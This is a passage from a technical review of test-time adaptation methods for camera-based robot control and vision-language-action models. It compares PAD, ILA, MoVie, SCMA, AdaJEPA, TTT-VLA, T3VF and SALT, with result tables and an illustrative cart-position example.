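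They also found that updating helps more on tasks that depend heavily on vision. To measure this dependence, they trained a blind agent that receives only its own previous actions. In the training environment, it scored 646 on Cartpole balance, where plain SAC scored 978, but only 3 on Finger spin, where SAC scored 809. A better encoder has less to recover on Cartpole balance, which may be why PAD helped so little there.

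In CRLMaze, where the agent walks through a maze and chooses from a few discrete actions, the order reversed. These are mean returns over ten seeds:

| Maze | Plain policy | Inverse dynamics, frozen | Inverse dynamics, updated | Rotation, frozen | Rotation, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 371 | 585 | −416 | 729 | 681 |
| New walls | −380 | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| New floor | −320 | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
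| New ceiling | −171 | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| New lighting | −30 | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

Updating on rotation helped in all four altered mazes, although only the gain under new lighting is clearly larger than the standard errors. Updating on inverse dynamics hurt in all four, and under new lighting it reduced the return from 239 to −460. A random agent scores −900 there, so the updates removed about 60% of the policy's advantage over random actions.

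The training maze gives the clearest evidence of harm. Inverse-dynamics updates lowered the return there from 585 to −416, even though nothing in the maze had changed. PAD's harmlessness in unaltered DMControl scenes therefore doesn't carry over to every task. Before updating, the inverse-dynamics policy beat the rotation policy in three of the four altered mazes, so a policy's good performance when frozen doesn't show that its self-supervised task will produce useful updates.

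Hansen and colleagues conjecture that the self-supervised gradients must correlate with those of the main task, and that predicting one of a few discrete actions may be too easy to be useful. They did not measure the correlation. When PAD predicts actions, every example in a batch has the same answer, which may also have contributed. An agent that walks forward for many steps trains its second head on "forward" every time, whereas one image can supply all four rotations.

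An independent test found much the same pattern. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents with a camera and a position sensor could navigate to given coordinates in simulated apartments they had not trained in. Each adapting agent first made about 166,000 moves in the altered setting, updating without a reward. The table gives success rates over 1,100 episodes, in per cent.

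| Camera image | Plain policy | Action prediction, frozen | Action prediction, updated | Rotation, frozen | Rotation, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8 | 98.5 | 37.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Narrower view | 42.5 | 45.7 | 32.9 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| Out of focus | 75.9 | 83.4 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 79.2 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 72.7 | 57.9 | 67.1 | 60.4 |
| Spattered lens | 33.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 61.1 |

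Action-prediction updates lowered success in every row, including the one with a clean image. The length of the run may explain part of the drop, but the rotation updates ran just as long and lowered success on clean images by only four points.

With the image out of focus, rotation updates raised success by 47 points, but mostly because training with the rotation task had made the frozen policy much worse than the plain one. The gain over the plain policy was only three points. With a spattered lens, that gain was a more convincing 27 points. Training on the true reward for the same number of moves brought success there to 91.8%, so rotation updates achieved about half the improvement possible with the true reward. With a cracked lens, rotation updates made the policy worse.

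### Which objectives keep enough information

Even a perfectly optimised self-supervised task can produce features that lack something the policy needs. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* examines when this can happen. It calls features sufficient if any two states with the same features also have the same value Q*(s, a) for every action a, where Q* is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. It then compares three objectives, in which Z stands for the current features, A for the action and Z′ for later features:

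```
forward:      I(Z′; Z, A)
state-only:   I(Z′; Z)
inverse:      I(A; Z′ | Z)
```

I(X; Y) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The paper proves that features which maximise the forward objective are sufficient for every reward function. Intuitively, if features and actions predict as much as possible about future features, they also predict as much as possible about future rewards, so knowing the full state would not improve the prediction. The drawback is that the features must retain everything that is predictable, including a predictable background irrelevant to the task.

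The state-only and inverse objectives have no such guarantee. The counterexample for inverse dynamics is a pair of states that differ only in something the agent can't control. It holds even if the features must also predict the immediate reward, because both states can give the same immediate reward but require different actions.

The proofs assume that the data cover every state, the models fit perfectly, and the observations reveal the full state. These conditions favour the objectives, so an objective that fails under them should also fail on a real robot, where the guarantee for forward prediction may not hold.

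The paper also tested the theory in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. It trained encoders on 50,000 random moves, froze them, and then trained a policy on their features. The inverse-dynamics encoder recorded the fruit's position poorly, since the paddle doesn't control the fruit, and the resulting policy learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. Random coloured circles in the background widened the gap. The paper gives the everyday example of a car at a traffic light. The car doesn't control the light, so features trained this way may omit the light's colour.

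Sufficient features let some controller act well, but PAD's control head is fixed, so a policy already in use needs features that this particular head can use. For the cart with the offset camera, the features z = x + 1 contain everything about the cart's position, and a forward model that predicts z′ = z + a makes no error, but the cart still stops in the wrong place. Forward prediction protects better against losing information, but it can't ensure that the features still correspond to the same states as when the control head learned to use them.

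### Training on several tasks

Combining self-supervised tasks might help where one task alone does not. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients, so its inner product with the real task's gradient is the weighted sum of the individual inner products. A well-aligned task can therefore compensate for a poorly aligned one, or be canceled out by it.

In *Multi-task Self-Supervised Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues trained one encoder on rotation, inverse dynamics and CURL along with the reward. Despite the title, their method (MSSA) makes no updates during deployment, so the results show only how well the self-supervised tasks help during training. Across eight DMControl tasks, MSSA averaged 583 in strongly recoloured scenes, compared with 513 for PAD. With video backgrounds, MSSA averaged 445 and PAD 441.

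Wu and colleagues conclude that several tasks generalise better than one. But MSSA also trained on images randomly converted to greyscale, which directly prepared it for colour changes. Without them, it scored 520 on the recoloured scenes, barely ahead of PAD, though its video score rose to 499.

Their baseline with the same image alterations but no self-supervised tasks gives a cleaner comparison. It scored 544 on colours and 392 on video, and adding the three tasks raised those scores by 39 and 53 points. Dropping rotation raised the colour score from 583 to 617, so more tasks were not always better. All these averages are over three seeds per method. Wu and colleagues suggest updating on the combined tasks during use, but they did not try it.

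### Confidence as a training signal

For a policy that chooses among discrete actions, lowering the entropy, as Tent does, shifts probability towards the leading action and can change which action leads. Many continuous policies, including those trained with SAC, instead output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell-shaped distribution over commands. The entropy of such a Gaussian is

H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

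This formula doesn't contain μ, so minimising H narrows the distribution but gives no direction in which to move the mean, which is the command a robot normally executes in deployment. The mean can change only as a side effect, through layers it shares with σ.

Self-driving planners that output a path as a list of coordinates give no probabilities from which to compute an entropy. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) solves this by treating the choice of path as a choice among five directions. Its main planner scores 8,192 candidate four-second paths and picks the one with the highest score. Entropy over all the candidates would be misleading because near-identical paths get near-identical scores, so minimising it would penalise directions with many near-duplicates, such as straight ahead.

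Centaur therefore samples 100 candidate paths and groups them into sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. It adds up the scores in each group, converts the five totals to probabilities, and computes their entropy. Before each new plan, it averages the entropy gradients from four earlier frames and takes one gradient step. Unlike PAD, it updates the part that scores the paths and leaves the image-processing layers fixed.

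On a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into a score out of 100, Centaur raised the planner from 90.3 to 92.6, about halfway to the human drivers' score of 94.8. Minimising entropy over the 100 candidates without grouping them into the five directions reached 91.8, so most of the gain did not depend on the grouping. Sima and colleagues also tested a planner that outputs coordinates directly, after training it to estimate its own uncertainty. Minimising that continuous uncertainty raised its score from 83.4 to 84.2, while minimising entropy over groups of candidate paths raised it to 85.7. This fits the idea that entropy works better on discrete choices.

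The tests were open-loop: the benchmark scored each planned path, but the plan did not affect the next camera image, so the tests did not measure errors that build up as an adapting car drives. Entropy also gives little help when the planner is confidently wrong. High entropy flagged 62.8% of the frames in which the planner scored zero, so in the other 37% it failed without being especially uncertain. In a separate set of difficult scenes, Centaur improved on the original planner in nine of ten categories. In the tenth, which has only 11 scenes and tests yielding, for example to pedestrians, its score fell from 71.6 to 59.3.

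For continuous control, *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) found Tent ineffective on walking robots and used the critic instead, a network that learns during training to estimate the return of each action. The researchers froze the critic and updated the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns. They also rewarded high entropy in the critic's estimates, the opposite of Tent, to keep the policy away from actions with overconfident estimates. On a real four-legged robot with weights on its legs, the average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150.

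An accurate critic is an attractive signal because its gradient is close to that of the real task. However, these robots used body sensors and faced physical changes. Under a visual shift, the critic would receive the same altered images as the policy. With the offset camera, the critic would rate stopping where z = 4 highest, and the cart would still stop at 3.

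## Matching new images to the features seen in training

When the cart's camera reads one unit too high, a record of the training features can correct the error, though action prediction can't. Suppose the cart spent equal time at every position from 0 to 10 in training, so its features ran from 0 to 10 and averaged 5. With the faulty camera, they run from 1 to 11 and average 6. If the encoder has an adjustable offset, it can restore the old mean by subtracting 1, and the cart stops at 4 again.

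*Feature alignment* methods change the encoder until the features of the new images follow the same distribution as the training features, but leave the control head unchanged. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists alignment as one of three families of test-time adaptation, alongside entropy minimisation and training on a model's own confident answers. Alignment is based on the premise, shared by *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that visual shifts cause harm by moving features outside the region that training covered densely.

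### Matching features with a discriminator

*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied this to camera-based control. In its method, ILA, the agent first makes random moves in the training simulator. ILA stores up to a million of these moves, recording each action and the features before and after it. The features are lists of 100 numbers, so the robot doesn't have to keep any training images.

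In the new setting, the robot again moves at random. Because it follows the same random policy in both settings, it visits similar arrangements, so any difference between the two sets of features should come from the changed appearance. If the stored features came instead from successful episodes and the new ones from a failing policy, the two sets would differ even with a perfect encoder.

A separate network, the discriminator D, then learns to tell stored features from new ones, while the encoder F learns to make them indistinguishable. Both work on the same quantity,

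J_adv = E[D(z)] + E[1 − D(F(o))]

where z is a stored feature vector, o is a new image and E denotes an average. The discriminator's updates raise J_adv and the encoder's updates lower it. ILA also trains two small dynamics networks on the stored moves. One predicts the next features and the other predicts the action. ILA then freezes both and adds their prediction errors on the new moves to the encoder's loss. Unlike PAD, it needs no second task during the policy's original training, so it can adapt a policy that is already finished.

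Yoneda and colleagues tested ILA on nine DMControl tasks, keeping one visual change fixed throughout each adaptation. With a strong change of background, ILA raised the average return of a plain SAC policy from 214 to 311. Two policies trained on altered images gained more, with SVEA rising from 450 to 732 and DrQ-v2 from 226 to 595. ILA helped in 26 of the 27 combinations of task and policy. As the visual changes became stronger, returns fell quickly for unadapted policies and more slowly for adapted ones.

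Another comparison, between ILA and PAD, started from a SAC policy trained with the inverse dynamics task that PAD requires. That policy averaged 835 in the unaltered scenes.

| Change | Frozen | PAD | ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 213 | 279 | 425 |
| Colours | 230 | 271 | 402 |
| Camera position | 319 | 326 | 412 |

ILA gained more than PAD under every change, but it recovered only about a third of the lost return when the background changed and less than a fifth when the camera position changed. It also used stored features and a separate phase of exploration, which PAD didn't have. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that PAD did poorly because predicting actions doesn't move the new features back towards the training distribution.

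On a real UR-5 arm, a policy trained in simulation to move the gripper to a red disc succeeded in 15% of 20 attempts without adaptation, because it drove the gripper to the edge of the table wherever the disc was. After ILA aligned the features using random movements of the real arm, success rose to about 90%. This gain is much larger than PAD's on its real arm, but ILA started with a policy that had almost completely failed.

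Random movement is harmless above an empty table but riskier near people or fragile goods. Yoneda and colleagues also found that performance doesn't rise steadily as the updates continue. Without a reward, an operator has no direct way to know when to stop updating.

### A frozen dynamics model as the teacher

When Yoneda and colleagues removed the discriminator and kept only the dynamics loss, adaptation hurt performance. With DrQ-v2, the average return under changed colours fell from 234 to 117. They suggest that the new features were too far from anything the dynamics networks had learned, so the gradients were misleading. Removing the dynamics loss and keeping the discriminator made almost no difference.

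*MoVie* nevertheless relies on a dynamics loss alone, and it works for changed camera views. It adapts policies trained with TD-MPC or its relative MoDem, which plan using a learned model of how actions change the features. MoVie freezes this model, d, and minimises

L = ‖d(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖

where h is the encoder, o and o′ are the images before and after a move, and a is the action. If a command shifted the features in a certain way under the old camera, the encoder must learn to make them shift that way under the new one. This loss would not correct the offset cart, whose track is the same everywhere. Most real scenes are less uniform. A cube moves only when the gripper touches it, for instance, and such differences help tie features to particular arrangements.

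Part of MoVie's success probably comes from where it makes its changes. It inserts two *spatial transformer* layers, one before the encoder's first convolutional layer and one after. In each, a small network computes six numbers from the layer's input. The numbers define an affine transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing), which the layer applies by resampling its input. The two layers learn at least ten times as fast as the rest of the encoder, so much of the correction can be geometric.

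MoVie needs no stored training data and no separate collection phase. While the policy attempts its task, MoVie keeps the latest 256 moves and makes 32 updates after every step, compared with one for PAD. The updates usually converge within a few episodes.

The tests cover 11 DMControl tasks, four tasks with a simulated xArm robot and three with Adroit, a simulated human-like hand. The researchers trained each policy with a single fixed camera and then changed the view in four ways. They moved the camera to a new fixed position, moved it continuously around the scene, shook it randomly at every step, or widened its field of view. Each cell shows the score without adaptation and then with MoVie.

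| View | DMControl (return) | xArm (success, %) | Adroit (success, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training view, no adaptation | 852 | 87 | 74 |
| New position | 396 → 623 | 16 → 46 | 8 → 34 |
| Moving | 606 → 674 | 20 → 42 | 15 → 45 |
| Shaking | 442 → 558 | 42 → 45 | 30 → 63 |
| Wider field of view | 527 → 771 | 34 → 75 | 31 → 68 |

*MoVie* reports relative improvements of 33% on DMControl, 86% on xArm and 152% on Adroit, and concludes that the method suits manipulation best. The low starting scores exaggerate the contrast between the benchmarks. MoVie recovered about 46%, 41% and 60% of the lost performance, respectively.

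It did best with the wider field of view, recovering at least three quarters of the loss in each family. This is expected from its design, because widening the view shrinks the image, which an affine transformation can undo. It can't undo the effects of moving the camera, which reveals different sides of objects and changes which parts of the scene are hidden. Most of the average gain on the xArm for a new camera position also came from reaching, where success rose from 3% to 95%. Success at pushing went from 46% to 48%, and at putting a peg in a box from 5% to 6%.

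Camera shake was hard for the xArm policies, probably because random camera motion adds changes between images that the action didn't cause, so even a perfect encoder would leave a large prediction error.

The experiments also show why the teacher, here the dynamics model, should stay frozen. When the researchers updated it along with the encoder, the average return over the four view changes on Finger spin was 211, compared with 747 for MoVie and 385 without adaptation. On Ball in cup, it was 553, compared with 960 for MoVie and 876 without adaptation. The cart's trainable prediction head caused a similar problem. *MoVie* includes no tests on a real robot.

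### Converting the image before it reaches the policy

*Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the encoder unchanged. Its method, SCMA, trains a converter that turns each new image into a clean one before the policy receives it. The training signal comes from a frozen *world model*, which learned in the original setting to predict images from earlier images and actions.

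The converter's loss has three parts. The first requires the converted image to agree with the one that the world model reconstructs from the converted sequence and the actions. The second requires another network to recover the original image from the converted one, which discourages the converter from producing a clean picture of some other situation. The third requires the world model to predict the rewards from the converted images. This third part needs rewards in the new setting, so the full method isn't self-supervised.

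Zhou and colleagues also ran SCMA without the reward term. These are average returns over five DMControl tasks:

| Change | SCMA with rewards | SCMA without rewards | PAD | MoVie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video background | 841 | 317 | 159 | 58 |
| Moving camera | 861 | 451 | 703 | 713 |
| Colours | 906 | 646 | 652 | 196 |
| A quarter of the image masked | 895 | 312 | 140 | 66 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that SCMA has the highest average of the adaptation methods even without rewards. Its lead over PAD is small, 432 to 413, and PAD does better under two of the four changes. The methods also start from different kinds of policy, so the scores don't isolate the effect of adapting. MoVie's results suggest that a method designed for camera geometry can't be relied on for other visual changes.

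One converter can work with several policies. A converter trained during adaptation to video backgrounds on one Walker task scored 956 when moved to Walker stand, about the same as the 953 scored by a converter trained on Walker stand itself. Adding a converter trained with one policy to a quite different policy raised the second policy's average return on masked images from 276 to 519.

SCMA needs far more experience than MoVie. Zhou and colleagues let it adapt for 100,000 steps, or 400,000 with video backgrounds. On the video tasks, it reached 90% of its final score after 10 to 180 episodes, which took between ten minutes and 6.6 hours on one graphics card. Those runs used rewards. The real-robot evidence comes only from recordings. SCMA helped a separate network infer a robot's actions from altered footage, recovering between a tenth and a third of the lost accuracy, but no robot acted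 on the converted images.

### World models that keep learning

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the world model itself, which predicts features instead of images. A planner tests many action sequences in the model, picks the one whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image, carries out the first few actions and plans again. Before each new plan, AdaJEPA takes one gradient step to reduce the model's prediction error on the five latest transitions. This step updates the last layers of both the encoder and the predictor. AdaJEPA restores the original weights at the start of the next episode.

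AdaJEPA therefore changes the part that MoVie freezes. It can do so more safely because no control head depends on the old features, and the planner compares predictions with a goal that passes through the same encoder. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, AdaJEPA gave clear gains under blur, noise and dim light, and added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan in timing tests. The gains were modest when the block or a fixed marker turned red, probably because the model used colour to distinguish them.

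The obvious explanation for the gains is that the model gets better at predicting what each action will do. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, found that this is mostly wrong. For each plan, they compared the adapted model's predictions with the frozen model's over 64 candidate action sequences. They split the difference into a *shared shift*, which is the same for every candidate, and a remainder that depends on the actions. They then ran the planner with only one part at a time, on a task of pushing objects of different shapes:

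| Predictions used by the planner | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 34.1 |
| Adapted | 59.6 |
| Frozen, plus the shared shift | 58.0 |
| Adapted, minus the shared shift | 33.5 |

Adding the same vector to every prediction is equivalent to moving the goal by that vector in the opposite direction. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting the planner's aim, much as subtracting 1 corrects the cart's. The direction matters, since random shifts of the same size didn't help and reversing the shift lowered success by 10.7 points. Under visual changes on this task, the shared shift alone recovered 82% of the 13.3-point gain with blur, 74% of the 12.7-point gain with darkening, and more than the full 10.7-point gain when the pusher turned red.

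An even simpler correction, which adds the average of recent prediction errors to the frozen model's output, recovered 78% of the gain in the main test. It gave no detectable gain on another world model, so it isn't a general replacement. But it's a good first option for someone who worries about altering a network during deployment.

The result also depends on the objective. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) adds a term for the plan's predicted cost. When Zou and colleagues removed the shared shift from that method's updates on one world model, the full gain of about nine points remained.

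Other recent methods change less of the model. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) freezes both the encoder and predictor and trains small correction modules around them. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) freezes the whole model and estimates how the effect of the actions has changed, while controlling the rate of false alarms. For large policies, *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) includes a baseline, ActMAD, that matches only the means and variances of internal activations to stored values. With ActMAD, the learning rate that suited one policy made another fail every episode with unaltered images.

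The methods differ considerably in what they need:

| Method | Kept from training | Experience in the new setting | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA | Stored features and actions | Separate phase of random movement | Encoder |
| MoVie | The policy's own dynamics model | Ordinary task attempts, latest 256 moves | Encoder and added spatial layers |
| SCMA | World model that predicts images | Many task attempts, with rewards for the best results | Converter in front of the policy |
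| AdaJEPA | The planner's own world model | Latest five transitions | Last layers of encoder and predictor |

### When the distributions match but the states don't

Suppose the cart's encoder produces z = 10 − x. Since the cart spends equal time at every position from 0 to 10, these mirrored features are spread evenly over the same range, and no discriminator could tell them from the originals. When the cart is at 3, the feature is 7, so the controller backs the cart up to lower the feature to 4. Moving back to 2 raises the feature to 8, and the cart keeps reversing until it reaches the end of the track.

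A dynamics loss would rule this out, because an action of 1 should raise the feature by 1 but here lowers it by 1. Yet ILA worked just as well without its dynamics loss. Presumably the encoder starts close enough to the correct mapping that small updates rarely lead to a mirrored one. A converter that must learn its whole mapping in the new setting is more likely to learn a wrong one, which may be one reason SCMA depends so heavily on rewards.

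Dynamics can't show whether the encoder correctly represents things the robot doesn't control. Suppose a disc marks where the arm should push a cube, and the disc is on the left in half of the episodes and on the right in the other half. An encoder that swaps left and right for the disc produces the same 50/50 split. Because the arm never moves the disc, every prediction about motion can still be correct even though the arm pushes the cube to the wrong side every time.

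Unequal frequencies can even make the loss favour the swapped encoder. If the disc was on the left in 70% of training episodes but is there in only 30% after deployment, the correct encoder produces a 30/70 split that doesn't match the stored features. The swapped encoder, which is wrong on every image, produces a 70/30 split that matches them perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is built into the objective. Every mapping that reproduces the right distribution minimizes their matching loss, but only one of these mappings is correct. If time and actions are ignored, ten equally likely images allow 10!, or 3,628,800, such mappings. If all ten images had different probabilities, only one mapping would remain. Rewards can help distinguish between mappings, because a swapped image would come with the wrong reward. In their tests with video backgrounds, removing the reward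 term cut the return on Ball in cup from 809 to 215. They found that this term helped the converter preserve small but important details such as the ball.

Paired images remove the ambiguity. *UniLatent* (2026) transfers policies between robots by rendering matching scenes and training one encoder to reproduce the other's features image by image, so giving an image the features of a different one raises the loss. But a robot facing an unexpected change has no image of the same moment under the old conditions.

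Even a method that avoids swaps can't distinguish a changed camera from a changed set of states. The cart's camera gives readings from 1 to 11 if it reads one unit too high while the cart works between 0 and 10, or if it is accurate and the cart now works between 1 and 11. Actions change the readings by the same amounts in both cases, and matching subtracts 1 in both. This corrects the faulty camera's readings, but it makes the cart with the accurate camera stop at 5 instead of 4.

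ILA's random movements reduce this risk by making the two sets of states similar, but they cover fewer of the states that matter. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that only a capable policy reaches some of them. In the pushing task, random movement would rarely bring the cube close to its target, so the stored features would barely constrain the encoder in the last few centimetres of a successful push.

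## Adapting large vision-language-action models during a task

PAD changes its whole encoder after every action, and ILA retrains an encoder on a long recording of random movements. Both approaches are hard to apply to a VLA model. OpenVLA, for example, contains a language model with seven billion parameters. Updating all of them at every step would be slow, and training on a long run of nearly identical images of one table could overwrite what the model learned from varied demonstrations. Methods for VLA models therefore usually freeze most of the network and train a small part.

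A common tool for this is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Other methods train only a few input vectors or rescale existing weights.

The training signal is harder to find. PAD's second head has to be trained alongside the policy, which for a large model means another compute-intensive training run. It would take less compute to use something the model already predicts and the robot can later check. Three methods from 2026 take their targets from the robot's joint readings, from the next camera frames, and from planned actions that the robot never carried out.

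### Tuning a latent prompt on the robot's own position

TTT-VLA, a method by Zhang and colleagues, starts from π0.5 and adds a latent prompt, which the model takes as input along with the image and the instruction. It also adds a network called the state expert, which predicts the gripper's position and whether it is open. The robot's sensors provide the correct values for these predictions, so no human labeling is needed.

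Both the actions and the state predictions come from *flow matching*, a technique that starts with random noise and turns it step by step into an output. To train it, one mixes the correct output with noise and has the network predict the direction between the two. If s is the true state, ε is noise and t is a random number between 0 and 1, the loss is

```
s_t     = (1 − t) s + t ε
L_state = E ‖v(s_t, t; o, c) − (ε − s)‖²
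```

where v is the state expert, o the image, and c the instruction together with the latent prompt z. At deployment, TTT-VLA repeats the step z ← z − η ∂L_state/∂z and changes nothing else.

This loss can detect an error that inverse dynamics misses, such as the cart's camera reading one unit too high. If a wheel sensor reported the cart's true position, the position predicted from the image would be off by one unit. State prediction should therefore help with a bumped camera, at least for the robot's own body, but it gives no direct information about the cube or the disc. Ji and colleagues make the related objection that a model can predict the robot's current state without representing how the scene changes when the robot acts.

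A better prompt for state prediction improves the actions only if the action network uses the prompt. Zhang and colleagues train it to do so in two stages. The action network doesn't receive the prompt in the first stage, and receives it half of the time in the second. The state loss trains the prompt and the state expert, while the action loss trains the rest of the model, so the prompt never receives a gradient from the action loss. The action network learns to use whatever the prompt contains, but training doesn't ensure that a step that improves state prediction will also improve the actions.

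Zhang and colleagues tested TTT-VLA in SimplerEnv, with policies trained on recordings of real robots and run on rendered images. These are success rates in per cent for a WidowX arm, with 200 episodes per task:

| Policy | Carrot on plate | Eggplant in basket | Spoon on towel | Stack cubes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 79.2 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 51.1 |
| With latent prompt, frozen | 69.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 41.5 | 63.5 |
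| With latent prompt, adapted | 74.5 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 | 67.4 |

Training with the prompt added 12.4 points and adapting it added 3.9, so most of the improvement over the plain policy came before deployment, as with PAD. The adapted policy succeeded in 145 episodes that the frozen one had failed, and failed in 114 where the frozen one had succeeded. Each episode starts from fresh noise, so some outcomes would change in both directions even with an unchanged policy, and the updates did not cause all 114 losses. If adaptation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

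Adaptation also raised the success rate of a simulated Google robot, from 68.9% to 72.4% in scenes rendered to resemble the real ones. The gain was smaller, from 58.6% to 60.1%, in versions with altered lighting, backgrounds and textures. With adaptation, a policy trained on data from nine kinds of robot improved from 28.5% to 31.6% on the WidowX tasks.

In most of the repairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, adaptation changed a single decision. In one example, the frozen and adapted policies moved almost identically until the gripper closed on a carrot. The frozen policy then kept pushing down against the table, as if it had not detected the grasp, while the adapted policy lifted the arm. This suggests that a small change to the prompt can matter if it comes at the right moment. It also suggests a limit to what such changes can do, since Zhang and colleagues saw mostly local corrections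 and few changes to longer sequences of behaviour.

The policy stays frozen while the robot makes about 800 attempts, so it does not adapt within a task. The method then runs 500 updates on the stored attempts, including failures. These updates take about 15 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, and the 1,000 updates for the Google robot take about 30 minutes. If each attempt on a real arm lasted 30 seconds, collecting 800 would take nearly seven hours. The WidowX benchmark has only 24 starting arrangements, so the stored attempts almost certainly included those used in the test.

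TTT-VLA has no real-robot results. On a different model, Ji and colleagues found that one prompt adapted on all four tasks lowered success from 64.1% to 63.3%, while separate prompts raised it to 66.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, sharing the prompt made almost no difference.

### Checking a predicted image against the next frames

A visual shift can do double damage to a VLA model that predicts future images, because its actions depend on the prediction. Park and colleagues adapt such a model, Mantis, with a method called T3VF. Mantis predicts the frame four steps ahead, and T3VF computes the error once the real frame arrives:

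```
L = (1/4) Σ L_img(predicted frame, frame that arrived)
```

The sum covers four such pairs, and L_img is the image loss from the model's original training. T3VF updates only the *query tokens*, a small set of learned inputs that the model uses to predict the image. The action features depend on the image features, so updating these tokens can also change the actions.

A large error doesn't always mean that the model misread the scene. Suppose it correctly predicts the gripper above the cube, but the action it samples moves the gripper to one side. The frame that arrives will differ from the prediction, and training on it would teach the model to expect the bad move. To screen out such cases, T3VF samples five actions a₁ to a₅ at each step and computes their variance,

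σ² = (1/5) Σ ‖a_k − ā‖²

where ā is their average, which the robot executes. T3VF keeps the step for training only if σ² falls in the lowest 30% of the last ten values. About three steps in ten should pass, so an update happens roughly every 13 steps.

The filter relies on low variance across the five samples, but all five can give the same wrong action. Tent's reliance on low entropy has the same weakness.

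Park and colleagues tested T3VF on LIBERO-Plus with two versions of Mantis, one fine-tuned on altered scenes and one trained only on standard LIBERO. The changes below are differences between the success rates in each row:

| Factor | Altered-scene training: frozen → updated (%) | Change | Standard training: frozen → updated (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 50.5 → 55.3 | +4.8 | 39.2 → 41.5 | +2.3 |
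| Lighting | 67.8 → 72.4 | +4.6 | 62.5 → 62.3 | −0.2 |
| Background | 60.3 → 63.0 | +2.7 | 28.9 → 28.7 | −0.2 |
| Noise | 47.4 → 48.2 | +0.8 | 45.9 → 44.8 | −1.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 29.0 → 31.8 | +2.8 | 15.7 → 16.5 | +0.8 |
| Object layout | 42.3 → 44.9 | +2.6 | 45.1 → 45.4 | +0.3 |
| Instruction | 47.8 → 49.2 | +1.4 | 41.8 → 42.6 | +0.8 |
| Average | 49.3 → 52.1 | +2.8 | 39.8 → 40.3 | +0.5 |

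On a benchmark with some 10,000 tasks, a gain of 2.8 points is well beyond chance, but a gain of 0.5 is not. T3VF therefore worked for the model that had already trained on this kind of change. The model that had not trained on such changes, which is the case adaptation is supposed to handle, gained more than one point only on camera changes.

Park and colleagues suggest that the unprepared model learns less from the training signal. Yoneda and colleagues' explanation of why ILA's dynamics loss fails on its own may also apply here: an image predictor never trained on green light may give poor gradients under it. The predictor may also reduce its loss just by predicting greener images, which wouldn't help the arm.

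The filter affected success when starting poses changed, the only condition in which Park and colleagues tested the parts separately. Updating without a filter raised success from 29.0% to 29.8%. A filter with a fixed variance threshold lowered it to 28.6%, while the filter that compares each step with recent steps raised it to 31.8%. With that filter, episodes took about 1.3 times as long as with the frozen model, compared with 1.7 times for unfiltered updates.

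### Learning from the unexecuted part of a plan

The method in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, called SALT, needs no extra head and no image prediction. It needs only a policy that plans further ahead than it acts. SmolVLA, a small open VLA model, plans 50 actions at a time and in these tests executes eight before replanning, which leaves 42 unused. If A_t is the chunk planned at replan t, H its length and E the number of actions executed, the leftover is

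Y_t = A_{t−1}[E : H]

Its actions line up one by one with the first H − E actions of the new chunk, because both cover the same moments.

Suppose fog covers the lens between two replans. The leftover came from a clear image and the new chunk comes from a foggy one. SALT trains the policy to produce the leftover when it receives the foggy image, plans again with the updated weights, and executes the first eight actions of that plan. At the next replan, the target is the leftover of the corrected plan, so the correction passes from chunk to chunk. The loss is the policy's usual flow-matching loss with the leftover as the correct answer:

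```
X_τ = (1 − τ) Y_t + τ ε
L   = E ‖M ⊙ (v(X_τ, τ, o_t, s_t, g) − (ε − Y_t))‖²
```

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1, s_t contains the robot's joint readings, and g is the instruction. The mask M limits the loss to the actions that overlap.

The robot could instead carry out the old plan, but that plan ends after 42 actions and, unlike an updated policy, doesn't respond to new images.

SALT changes very little of the network. It adjusts certain weight matrices in the layers through which the action network attends to the image and instruction features. It factors each matrix by singular value decomposition, W = U diag(σ) Vᵀ, and multiplies each value in σ by exp(β). The limit |β| ≤ 0.15 keeps every multiplier between 0.86 and 1.16. SmolVLA has 2,560 adjustable β values, and GR00T N1.7, a VLA model from Nvidia, has 24,576. Unlike PAD, SALT leaves the encoder unchanged and adjusts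 how the action network uses the altered features. Each update takes five gradient steps, and the β values reset to zero at the start of every episode.

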